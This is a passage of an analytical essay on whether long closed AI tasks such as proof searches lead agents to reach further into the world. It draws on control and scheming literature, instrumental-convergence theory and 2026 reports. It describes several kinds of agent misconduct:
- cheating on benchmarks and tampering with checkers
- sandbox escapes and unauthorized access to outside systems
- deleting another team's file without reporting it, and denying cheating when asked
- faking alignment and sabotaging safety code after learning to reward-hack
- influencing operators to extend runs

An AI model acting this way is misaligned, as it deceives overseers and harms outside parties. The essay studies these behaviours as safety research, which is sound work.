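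But a constant error rate doesn't fit the results. At a constant rate, a model with an even chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake would get about 4.5% of steps wrong from the start. These models made almost no mistakes on the first step, and their error rate rose as they went along. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The model made more errors when the record contained more of them. Very large models handled a long, correct record almost perfectly, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

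Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, while large models without reasoning could not manage more than six. These are 2025 models, and today's are much stronger.

In this experiment the footprint is zero at every length, but the task still gets much harder as it gets longer. The difficulty came from the models' mistakes and their tendency to repeat them. Larger models and more reasoning helped. A system can therefore get better at long tasks by making fewer mistakes, so a longer time horizon isn't in itself a sign that the system steers more of the world.

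Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied training instead of execution in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They built tasks that require the same decision rules and kind of reasoning but take different numbers of actions to finish. The paper's lay summary mentions Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. In Sudoku, leaving more cells empty makes the task longer without changing the rules.

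Greater length alone made training severely unstable. One cause is that a model still learning rarely reaches a solution. If it has an even chance of getting each move right, it completes 10 moves about once in a thousand attempts and 20 moves about once in a million. The other cause is that a pass or fail at the end doesn't show which moves were responsible, so training can penalize good moves along with the one that caused the failure. Kim and colleagues got better results by letting the model fill several cells in one action or by giving it subgoals.

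Models trained this way also did better on versions of the task longer than those in their training. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an online summary of the study, models trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. They had more trouble with puzzles that needed a solving technique missing from their training.

The puzzle therefore doesn't fix the number of steps. Bundling moves reduces it, and poor training can increase it. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compares two training methods on Sudoku puzzles that need at least 5, 10 or 15 turns. One method led the model to take more and more unnecessary turns, which made the agent's work longer without changing the puzzle, its checker or its footprint.

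Short training doesn't always carry over to longer tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on four-stage workflows until it completed all of them. The model then completed 25% of eight-stage workflows and none of the sixteen-stage ones. Even when it was given correct work for all the earlier stages, its accuracy on the stages after the fourth was 68.8% in the eight-stage workflows and 50.4% in the sixteen-stage ones. At those rates, it would complete the last four stages of an eight-stage workflow about 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%, and the last twelve of a sixteen-stage workflow about once in 3,700 attempts.

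Longer workflows also gave the model more and larger files to keep track of, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the files from that of the extra stages. This matters little for footprint, because the files are in the workspace too.

None of these experiments tests how far a capable agent would reach into the world if it could. The running sum contains no surprises except the model's own errors, and because Sinha and colleagues supply the plan, the model never has to do the replanning that Soares thinks leads to wanting. In Sudoku the model has to find the moves, but it can only write in cells. The researchers designed the tasks to have no footprint. They showed that tasks can get longer, and models can get better at long tasks, without the footprint growing. An agent with email and a bank account might still behave differently during a long proof.

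### A prover that nobody listens to

The hope that a fixed checker could make even a dangerous AI safe to use is older than today's language models. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a page from the former website Arbital, Yudkowsky presents it as a conversation between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways it could still do harm. Alice seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and Bob suggests that it might send signals through its circuits' electrical activity. She hides the existence of humans from it, and he replies that it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits of policy advice, and he points out that even those could steer people toward building another hostile AI.

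Alice finally proposes an AI that outputs only proofs of theorems people chose beforehand. The proofs must follow from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier receives the proofs, outputs 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this complete system might work.

This arrangement is far stricter than an ordinary closed task. Alice's extra precautions guard against an AI that doesn't care whether its proof passes and would use the text of the proof for something else. A million-line proof could easily hide a message, but in her design nobody reads the proof. People learn only one bit however long it is, so a longer proof doesn't give the AI more ways to affect them.

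Bob objects that the system has become useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, unproved at the time, has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He concedes that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead if people had always had such a machine. But his own field, the theory of safe AI, would be only a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is thinking up the theorems. When Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too, Bob withdraws his approval, since it could then smuggle a harmful idea into the design of future AI systems.

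Bob is asking whether the machine would protect the world from other AIs, which is a very demanding test. Advancing parts of mathematics by decades would be an enormous achievement by ordinary standards. His objection is still serious for anyone who hopes to do all important work through fixed checkers, because someone has to decide what to check, and an AI that helps decide has much wider influence than one that only supplies proofs.

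### Dividing long work into short tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed a looser restriction in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources, instead of one agent with lasting goals. A translation service might need vast knowledge of the world, but its task ends when it delivers the translation. Services could also help people develop better services, so progress wouldn't require an agent that pursues its own goals.

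Critics objected that customers want the outcome of a whole project, so somebody has to connect the pieces. A company that lets one agent run the project from start to finish may be faster than a rival whose staff pass work between services. The connected services might also behave like a single agent, even if none does alone. For example, one service might write advertisements, another choose who sees them, and a third set prices in response to sales. Someone who examined each service separately could miss that together they are steering thousands of customers.

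Carlsmith makes a related argument in *Scheming AIs* about the goals that developers train into a system. Carlsmith thinks much safety research doesn't require AIs with long-term goals. AIs without such goals could look for bugs in a codebase, run short experiments or write papers while people and other AIs supervise them over short periods.

Carlsmith thinks this can work even for a long project that people couldn't manage by themselves. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan and then, as events unfold, for the next steps. The AI cares only about the reward you give it for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If you can recognize good steps when you see them, the AI's best way to earn reward is to suggest them. It can therefore help steer events over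 a year, perhaps to the billion dollars, without caring whether you make the money.

A causal influence diagram shows why this might be safer. If the reward depended on the money at the end of the year, paths to it would run through every customer, supplier and regulator involved. When the reward arrives straight after each suggestion, before any of those people have responded, the only path runs through your judgment. Whether the project lasts one year or ten, the AI could gain only by influencing you, the person who rates its work.

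However, that person is not a fixed checker, and the AI can gain by persuading them. Carlsmith thinks such a failure would be fairly mild, because the AI would produce plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans designed for a takeover. But this assumes that the AI cares only about the next reward. Carlsmith lists four objections, one of which is that developers may not control their systems' goals well enough to ensure this. Another is that some necessary tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Yudkowsky's usual example is building nanotechnology that people can steer.

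The other two objections apply even if the method works. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one, and the method may not be able to compete with training an AI to pursue the long-term result. Carlsmith calls all four objections fair, and thinks people might well train AIs with long-term goals even where short-term goals would be enough.

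## The view that no running system is fully closed

A search for a proof runs on computers that somebody owns, pays for and can switch off. The kernel that checks the proof is also a program on a computer. On the view that no running system is fully closed, the diagram of the proof search therefore needs at least two more paths:

policy → operators' decisions → machines and running time → last draft → score

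policy → the computer that runs the checker → score

Both paths exist no matter how short the proof is. On the first, the agent could gain by persuading its operators to extend the run or by getting hold of machines they hadn't given it. The second is checker tampering, in which the agent gets a pass by influencing the checker or its inputs instead of doing the work.

But a path only makes an incentive possible, so the objection also needs a reason to expect that more machines or more time would help.

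### Taking resources that the goal doesn't mention

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) give such a reason in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to prove a claim that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued for informally, that agents with very different goals would all benefit from acquiring resources. They also mention the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently.

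Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into n regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it has put there limit its choice. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's score depends on how the regions end up:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. If people live in region h and the agent is indifferent to that region, we might hope that the agent would leave it alone.

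Whether an agent takes resources from a region h that it doesn't care about depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that gives back everything it uses and produces something extra. Building solar panels is roughly like this, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Let u be the best score the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from h. If a cheap lunch in h would provide the resources for a strategy that scores more than u, every optimal strategy takes resources from h. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from h can't score more than u in the other regions, and what happens in h doesn't affect the agent's score, so the strategy that uses the cheap lunch scores higher.

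Suppose the agent scores 1 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and 0 otherwise. It can't find a proof with its own machines, so u = 0, but it could with machines built from region h, so it takes what it needs from h. A mild concern for h wouldn't stop it. If the state of h can change the score by at most Δ, the result still holds whenever the better strategy scores more than u + Δ. With a penalty of up to 0.3 for damage to h, the agent still scores at least 0.7 by building the machines, compared with 0 if it doesn't.

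If the agent's own machines are enough to find the proof, however, u is already 1, extra resources can't raise it, and only a weaker theorem applies. Under that theorem, if the agent has a cheap lunch in h that doesn't interfere with its work elsewhere, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from h, though others may not.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, and it can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, with more weight on some regions than others. If it is indifferent to region h and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all the bits in h or all but one. If it cares about h, it turns some of those bits into 1s and burns nearly all the rest. This agent almost always has another bit to improve, so its task is more like raising a simulation score with no threshold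 than like a proof task, which ends when the kernel accepts the proof.

### What a bounded run changes

The theorems rest on assumptions that an actual run may not meet. The table compares these assumptions with a bounded proof run, in which the operators provide specific machines and a deadline, and the kernel returns a pass or a fail.

| Assumption | In a bounded proof run |
|---|---|
| The agent finds the best of all feasible strategies | Violated: it works by trial and error and may never think of the best one |
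| The agent chooses when to halt | Violated: the operators set a deadline |
| The agent stands outside its environment | Violated: it runs on machines that people can switch off |
| Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources | Violated if the agent takes things from people, because they will respond |
| The score depends only on the final state | Met: only the finished proof counts |
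| The agent can reach outside resources that repay their cost | Depends on the workspace |

Some of these violations make the problem worse. An agent that people can switch off has a reason to stop them, which the agent in the model lacks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model can't show when an agent of limited ability would start to seize resources, but they still expect a sufficiently powerful system that roughly maximizes its score to seize them if it can work out how.

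Benson-Tilsen and Soares see some promise in agents that don't maximize, such as one that accepts any plan above a set threshold. Pass-or-fail tasks have a threshold built in. But they point out that an agent could also reach a threshold by building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal, so a threshold may not make it safe.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, after working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. Minsky's example was alarming because the proof seemed to need far more computing power than people would provide, but existing computers were enough. This doesn't refute the theorems, because Claude isn't a perfect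 maximizer and a person worked with it.

An agent can't know this while it is still searching. Suppose each day of work by one machine has a 0.1% chance of finding a proof, and the agent has 1,000 machine-days. Its chance of success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Doubling the number of machines would raise that to about 86%, so the agent would gain a lot from having more. If the chance per machine-day is 1%, the agent is almost certain to succeed without them. If it is 0.001%, doubling the machines only raises the chance of success from about 1% to 2%.

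Extra machines are therefore most valuable for problems at the limit of what the agent can do with the machines it has. If the search were ten times as long and the agent had ten times as many machine-days, it would have the same reason to get more machines.

### A goal without a deadline

A deadline limits what the agent can do during the run, but the agent may still care about what happens afterward. Carlsmith argues that goals don't come with time limits by default. If developers train a model to solve math problems, "solve the math problem I've been given" seems a natural goal for it to learn. Even if the model has only five minutes for each problem, it may care whether the problem gets solved later.

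A model with such a goal might spend its five minutes writing a letter asking the world to solve the problem within the next century. That could be the better plan if the problem is too hard to solve in five minutes. But the letter earns no reward, so training would discourage it. Developers can also offer the model chances to give up reward now for more progress toward its goal later, and penalize it for taking them.

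Carlsmith thinks this kind of training is most promising before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might turn down the offer to keep its goal. It is also unclear what a model would learn from a time limit. During training it may measure time in words produced or steps taken, and a limit of 100 steps doesn't correspond to any fixed number of hours or days.

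A proof task reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An agent whose only goal is to get a theorem proved has nothing left to do once the kernel accepts a proof. If the run ends without one, another run would still serve that goal, and so would having more people and machines work on the proof.

### How often agents cheat or leave the workspace

*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a benchmark with an automated scorer broke into an outside company's systems. Two experts interviewed for the article disagreed about whether to call this "rogue" behavior, but neither thought the agents had turned malicious. The agents went into the outside world to do better on a closed task, as this view predicts. One incident can't show how common such behavior is, but several organizations have published rates.

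The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise; for example, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

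These rates cover more than checker tampering. Gray Swan also counts cases where an agent reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Anthropic measured sandbox escapes, which are closer to leaving the workspace. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running software. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company found in controlled tests that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less likely to escape than before.

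Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which the earlier Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The task was closed, since everything it required was in the simulation, but AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

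Cheating is common on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested cheated, and that most of them wouldn't admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes when the instructions didn't mention it. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. With the same tasks and checkers, explicit instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

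### Length, difficulty and the number of attempts

These rates would support the view much more strongly if they rose with task length. There is good reason to expect them to rise with difficulty. If a way of cheating works 60% of the time, an agent with a 95% chance of passing honestly would do worse by cheating, while one with a 10% chance would do much better. Longer tasks are usually harder, so cheating could become more common on them even if length itself had no effect.

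A large search can produce some cheating even with a model that rarely cheats. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one cheat is about 55% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.992^100) and over 99.9% in 1,000.

Agents that see each other's work can copy a cheat, so they aren't independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had an example to copy. Some may have taken this wording as permission. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

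Thousands of agents searching with a shared record would be exposed to this problem whether they worked for a month or an hour, because the effect comes from the number of agents and what they can see.

The published averages can't separate these explanations. Gray Swan's headline rates combine 25 scenarios and aren't broken down by task length, difficulty, or attempt number. To find the effect of length, researchers would need to compare long and short tasks that are equally difficult and allow the same number of attempts.

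### Habits that spread beyond the task

An agent that learns to cheat on closed tasks may also behave worse on other tasks. Anthropic's MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about ways to fool automatic tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to fool the tests, a behavior called reward hacking.

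As it did so, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with malicious users and faked agreement with its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training afterward made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on some tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere. This suggests that cheating does more harm to a model's other behavior when the model takes cheating to be forbidden.

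Faisal reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 again found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Vaid found that cheating can also carry over to new problems without any training. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with no examples to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

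This is a serious objection to treating closed tasks as harmless practice, because an agent trained with a weak checker can learn habits that it takes into open tasks, where it can affect many more people. But MacDiarmid and colleagues didn't compare long tasks with short ones. Their result applies to ten-minute coding exercises as much as to month-long ones, and it supports Christiano's suggestion that concern should focus on what training rewards across many tasks.

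### Few paths, but more to gain from them

Someone who thinks a fixed checker keeps the footprint constant can accept that the extra paths exist but reply that they are few. A proof search may have the same operators, machines and checker after a year as on the first day, while a shop keeps dealing with new parties.

This reply is right about the number of paths, but the agent may have more to gain from each one. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the operators stop a run, and that the agent will certainly find a proof if they don't. The chance that they stop it is about 10% over ten days and about 63% over 100 days, so the agent has much more to gain from influencing the same operators in the 100-day run.

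The time available to interrupt an AI depends on how long it runs. If it does a month of human work in an afternoon, its operators have only an afternoon in which to interrupt it. Saving the work regularly reduces the AI's incentive to prevent an interruption, because it then loses some time instead of the whole proof. The incentive can remain if the operators might never restart the run.

Operators can also remove some paths by running the agent on machines with no outside connection, waiting until it has finished, and then checking its proof on a separate computer. The agent can then affect the checker only through the text of the proof. If operators use several independently written checkers, a false proof would have to exploit a fault in every one.

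Isolating a model protects outside systems only if the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but it doesn't show how often a model would leave its workspace if it could, because many of those runs may have had no way out.

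Longer runs also give an agent more time to find a gap in its isolation. Even an isolated run has operators who must decide whether to continue it, and if they read progress reports to make that decision, the agent can influence them through the reports.

### Removing the incentive

The agent could also have a way to influence its operators but nothing to gain from using it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training agents on a score that ignores certain effects of their actions. Developers first decide which part of the world the agent shouldn't use as a means to its goal. Farquhar and colleagues call this the delicate state, Z. They then choose a default action d and score any other action a by

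E[U if the agent does a, but Z is as it would be under d]

Suppose an agent searching for a proof can ask its operators for more time. The operators will extend the run with probability 80% if the agent asks and 20% if it doesn't. The agent has a 70% chance of success with the extension and 50% without. Asking raises its expected score from 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. If the operators' decision is the delicate state and the default is not to ask, the new score is 0.54 either way, so the agent gains nothing by asking, however persuasive it is.

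Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent trained on the new score takes the long route, because its score is calculated as if the person will still be there. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

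In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever it shows them. The new score slowed the change in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the change, because even random recommendations altered their tastes a little. Removing an agent's incentive to influence something doesn't prevent side effects, so the method is safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

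They suggest that the programs that calculate an agent's reward may be stable if developers can isolate them. A proof checker seems a good candidate, since an agent that isn't trying to tamper with it is unlikely to break it by accident. People are harder to handle, because developers would need a causal diagram that includes the operators and an estimate of what the operators would have done if the agent had acted differently. Beyond a single step, experiments can't generally reveal this without further assumptions, though a simulation can. The method also wouldn't remove a habit of seeking influence that the agent had learned elsewhere.

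### Evidence that would decide the question

An experiment could give agents closed tasks that would take people an hour, a day or a month, with a way to cheat and some useful machines outside the workspace. The researchers would match the tasks for difficulty, for example by choosing ones that an agent with no way to cheat completes equally often. They would also fix the number of attempts and agents, and record how often the agents cheated and what they tried to influence.

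Part of this is already possible. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted ways to cheat in a set of programming and computer tasks so that a program can detect cheating without human or AI judgment. Efroni measured how often cheating occurred and whether instructions reduced it, including forms the instructions didn't anticipate. The same technique could work for tasks of different lengths.

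If agents cheated equally often on equally difficult tasks of every length, length wouldn't be the cause of the cheating. If they cheated more on longer tasks but always targeted the same checker or the same few machines, the extra paths would matter more with length but wouldn't become more numerous. If they also tried to influence a wider range of people and systems as tasks got longer, that would support the view that longer tasks require steering more of the world.

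The effect of running time would need a separate test, in which the same task takes an hour on fast machines and a week on slow ones. An isolated search such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run can show that a long task doesn't need outside help, but not what the agents would have done if they could have reached outside their environment.

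## Whether long proof searches depend on anything beyond the proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether, under these equations, a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so the equations would stop describing them at the point of blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

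In September 2026 about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI proved that blowup can happen, and Lean confirmed the proof. A search of this size is a good place to check whether closed tasks depend on more of the outside world as they get longer.

### How the search went

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumors on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had been training a new model since August 28, and they set it to work on every Millennium problem still open, along with some easier problems. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message others in their group. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them throughout.

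The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In A and B, no outside force acts on the fluid and every smooth flow stays smooth forever. In C and D, a smooth outside force is allowed and some smooth flow breaks down. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats, so fluid leaving on the right comes back in on the left. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so agents were looking for a proof and a disproof at the same time.

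One of the easier problems was about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blowup that needs no outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. If the Euler agents started no earlier than the rest, the Navier–Stokes agents had at most 38 hours left to use it.

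The staff stepped in twice more. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to other groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

That group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

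By running time this was a task of about four days, and by total work it was a far longer one.

### A hundred agents and ten thousand

The Euler run took about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes run took 880,000 if 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, or 380,000 if they worked for only the last 38. That is roughly 76 to 176 times as much work.

The extra work doesn't seem to have involved any new outside party. OpenAI describes the same tools and the same kind of isolation for the whole effort, and the Navier–Stokes agents had no customers, suppliers or officials to deal with. They mostly had more agents to deal with. If we treat the whole group as one agent, its 2.7 million messages are like notes to itself. But a single agent among the 10,000 might get its approach adopted by overselling it to the others. It can affect more agents as the group grows, but its effects still don't extend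 beyond OpenAI's computers.

The larger search did need much more from OpenAI's staff. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computing at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. A company can run 100 agents as a side project, but running 10,000 was a cost that OpenAI's staff had to decide was worthwhile, and they did so after seeing the Euler proof.

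The two runs fit the suggestion from the discussion of running systems that agents in a longer search may have more to gain from influencing outside parties, even if the search involves no more of them. The runs are not a controlled comparison, though, because Navier–Stokes is a harder problem and its agents had the Euler result to build on.

### Which inputs belong to the footprint

A proof search can depend on something that the agents have no reason to influence. The table groups what the run used by whether the agents could have affected it while they worked.

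| What the run used | Could the agents affect it during the run? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The computers assigned at the start, and the tools for running code | They could only use them | Workspace |
| Saved papers and web pages | No | Workspace |
| Agents moved from other problems | Yes, by making progress or appearing to | Footprint, through the staff's decision |
| The Euler result and ideas from other groups | Yes, through what they reported | Workspace on arrival; the decision to pass them on is in the footprint |
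| The newer model | Perhaps the decision to switch, but probably not the training | Workspace on arrival; the decision to switch may be in the footprint |
| The rumors that started the run | No, they came first | Neither |

The footprint is therefore a few decisions by one company's staff. The agents could have gained by influencing those decisions, whether or not any of them tried, and the obvious honest way to do so was to solve the Euler problem.

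The literature is the input that people are most likely to misclassify, because the proof owed so much to it. Quanta Magazine reports that both OpenAI and a rival pair of mathematicians relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had built blowups out of infinitely many smooth layers, but the force they needed to hold the layers together was not smooth, and the Clay Institute's problem requires a smooth force.

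The rival pair, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, got past this difficulty for three simpler sets of equations. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the strategy. Write N(u) = f to mean that the flow u solves the equations when the force f acts on it. Starting from a solution, add a correction that varies more rapidly in space:

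N(u + u′) = f + f′

The aim is to choose u′ so that it changes the flow a lot but the force only by a tiny amount f′. The construction repeats this step without end, using a more rapidly varying correction each time. In a simplified picture, stage k adds 1 to the top speed and 1/2^k to the force, so the speed grows without limit but the total force never exceeds 1. An actual proof also has to control how quickly the force varies, which is much of the difficulty.

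Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are still outside the footprint. They had published their papers before the run started, and the agents could not change those papers. The agents also had only a cached copy of the internet, so they could not ask either researcher for help.

### Whether the statement says what people meant

The kernel can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, as with the wrongly defined multiplication. The specification gap is the difference between what a checker tests and what the people who set the task wanted.

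*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (2026), a discussion that Tim Freeman started on the Lean community's chat forum, shows how wide the gap can be between a formal statement and the problem it is meant to express. In January 2026 participants examined a public Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem. It required a solution to last for an infinite time but stored the duration as an ordinary finite number, so no solution could qualify. It also let the solver choose the region of space where the equations had to hold, including an empty region, where any flow satisfies them. One participant, Mirek Olšák, used these mistakes to prove in a few lines both that there are no lasting smooth solutions and that there is no breakdown. Lean's kernel correctly accepted both proofs, although neither depended on how fluids behave.

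Another participant, Tomas Skrivan, then wrote a fresh version and found that even the choice between A and C was easy to misunderstand, because they look like opposites. A covers only fluids with no outside force, while C allows one, so both could be true if unforced flows always stay smooth and some forced flow doesn't. A blowup without any force would refute A and prove C, since a force of zero is a smooth force, but a blowup that needs a force would prove C without refuting A.

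OpenAI proved C and D. According to *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's public collection of the Lean files, the theorems state that for every positive viscosity there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. The theorem for infinite space also requires a solution's energy to stay bounded, as the Clay Institute does. The files come with instructions for checking them with the comparator tool.

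OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, which shows a blowup under an outside force, met the Clay Institute's terms, because statements C and D of the official problem description explicitly allow a smooth force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether it did, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the description, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The proof left open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which many people would have thought was the question. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster answered this in November with an unforced blowup, also verified in Lean.

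Some problems don't yet have a formal statement to prove. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection, marks its versions of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete and not valid targets. Until someone finishes those statements, the collection can't provide a fixed checker for a proof search on either problem.

AI can help find mistakes in statements. A participant in Freeman's discussion suggested adding known results about Navier–Stokes to the formal collection, because AI systems would probably prove them long before the open problem and expose errors in the definitions. A commenter on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) made the related point that people can revise a statement more often as proofs become easier to produce.

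In the September post on forced blowup, Tao calls solving these problems a proxy for the real goal, mathematical understanding. A kernel accepts a valid proof whether or not people can understand it. If understanding is the goal, success depends on whether people can learn from the proof, so the task is open.

### An algorithm found without human input

OpenAI's staff steered the Navier–Stokes search, so we can't tell from that run whether a large result needs steering. A result about 3-SAT from the following month helps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition involves three yes-or-no variables, as in "x is true or y is false or z is true". With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try, which is about 10^30 for 100 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that the worst cases always need time that grows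 like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, the number of variables. If the exponent were √n, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. The algorithm also counts the combinations of values that satisfy the formula. An internal Claude model discovered the result, and Anthropic published it with a proof in Lean. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), the paper credits Claude with finding the core algorithm without human intervention.

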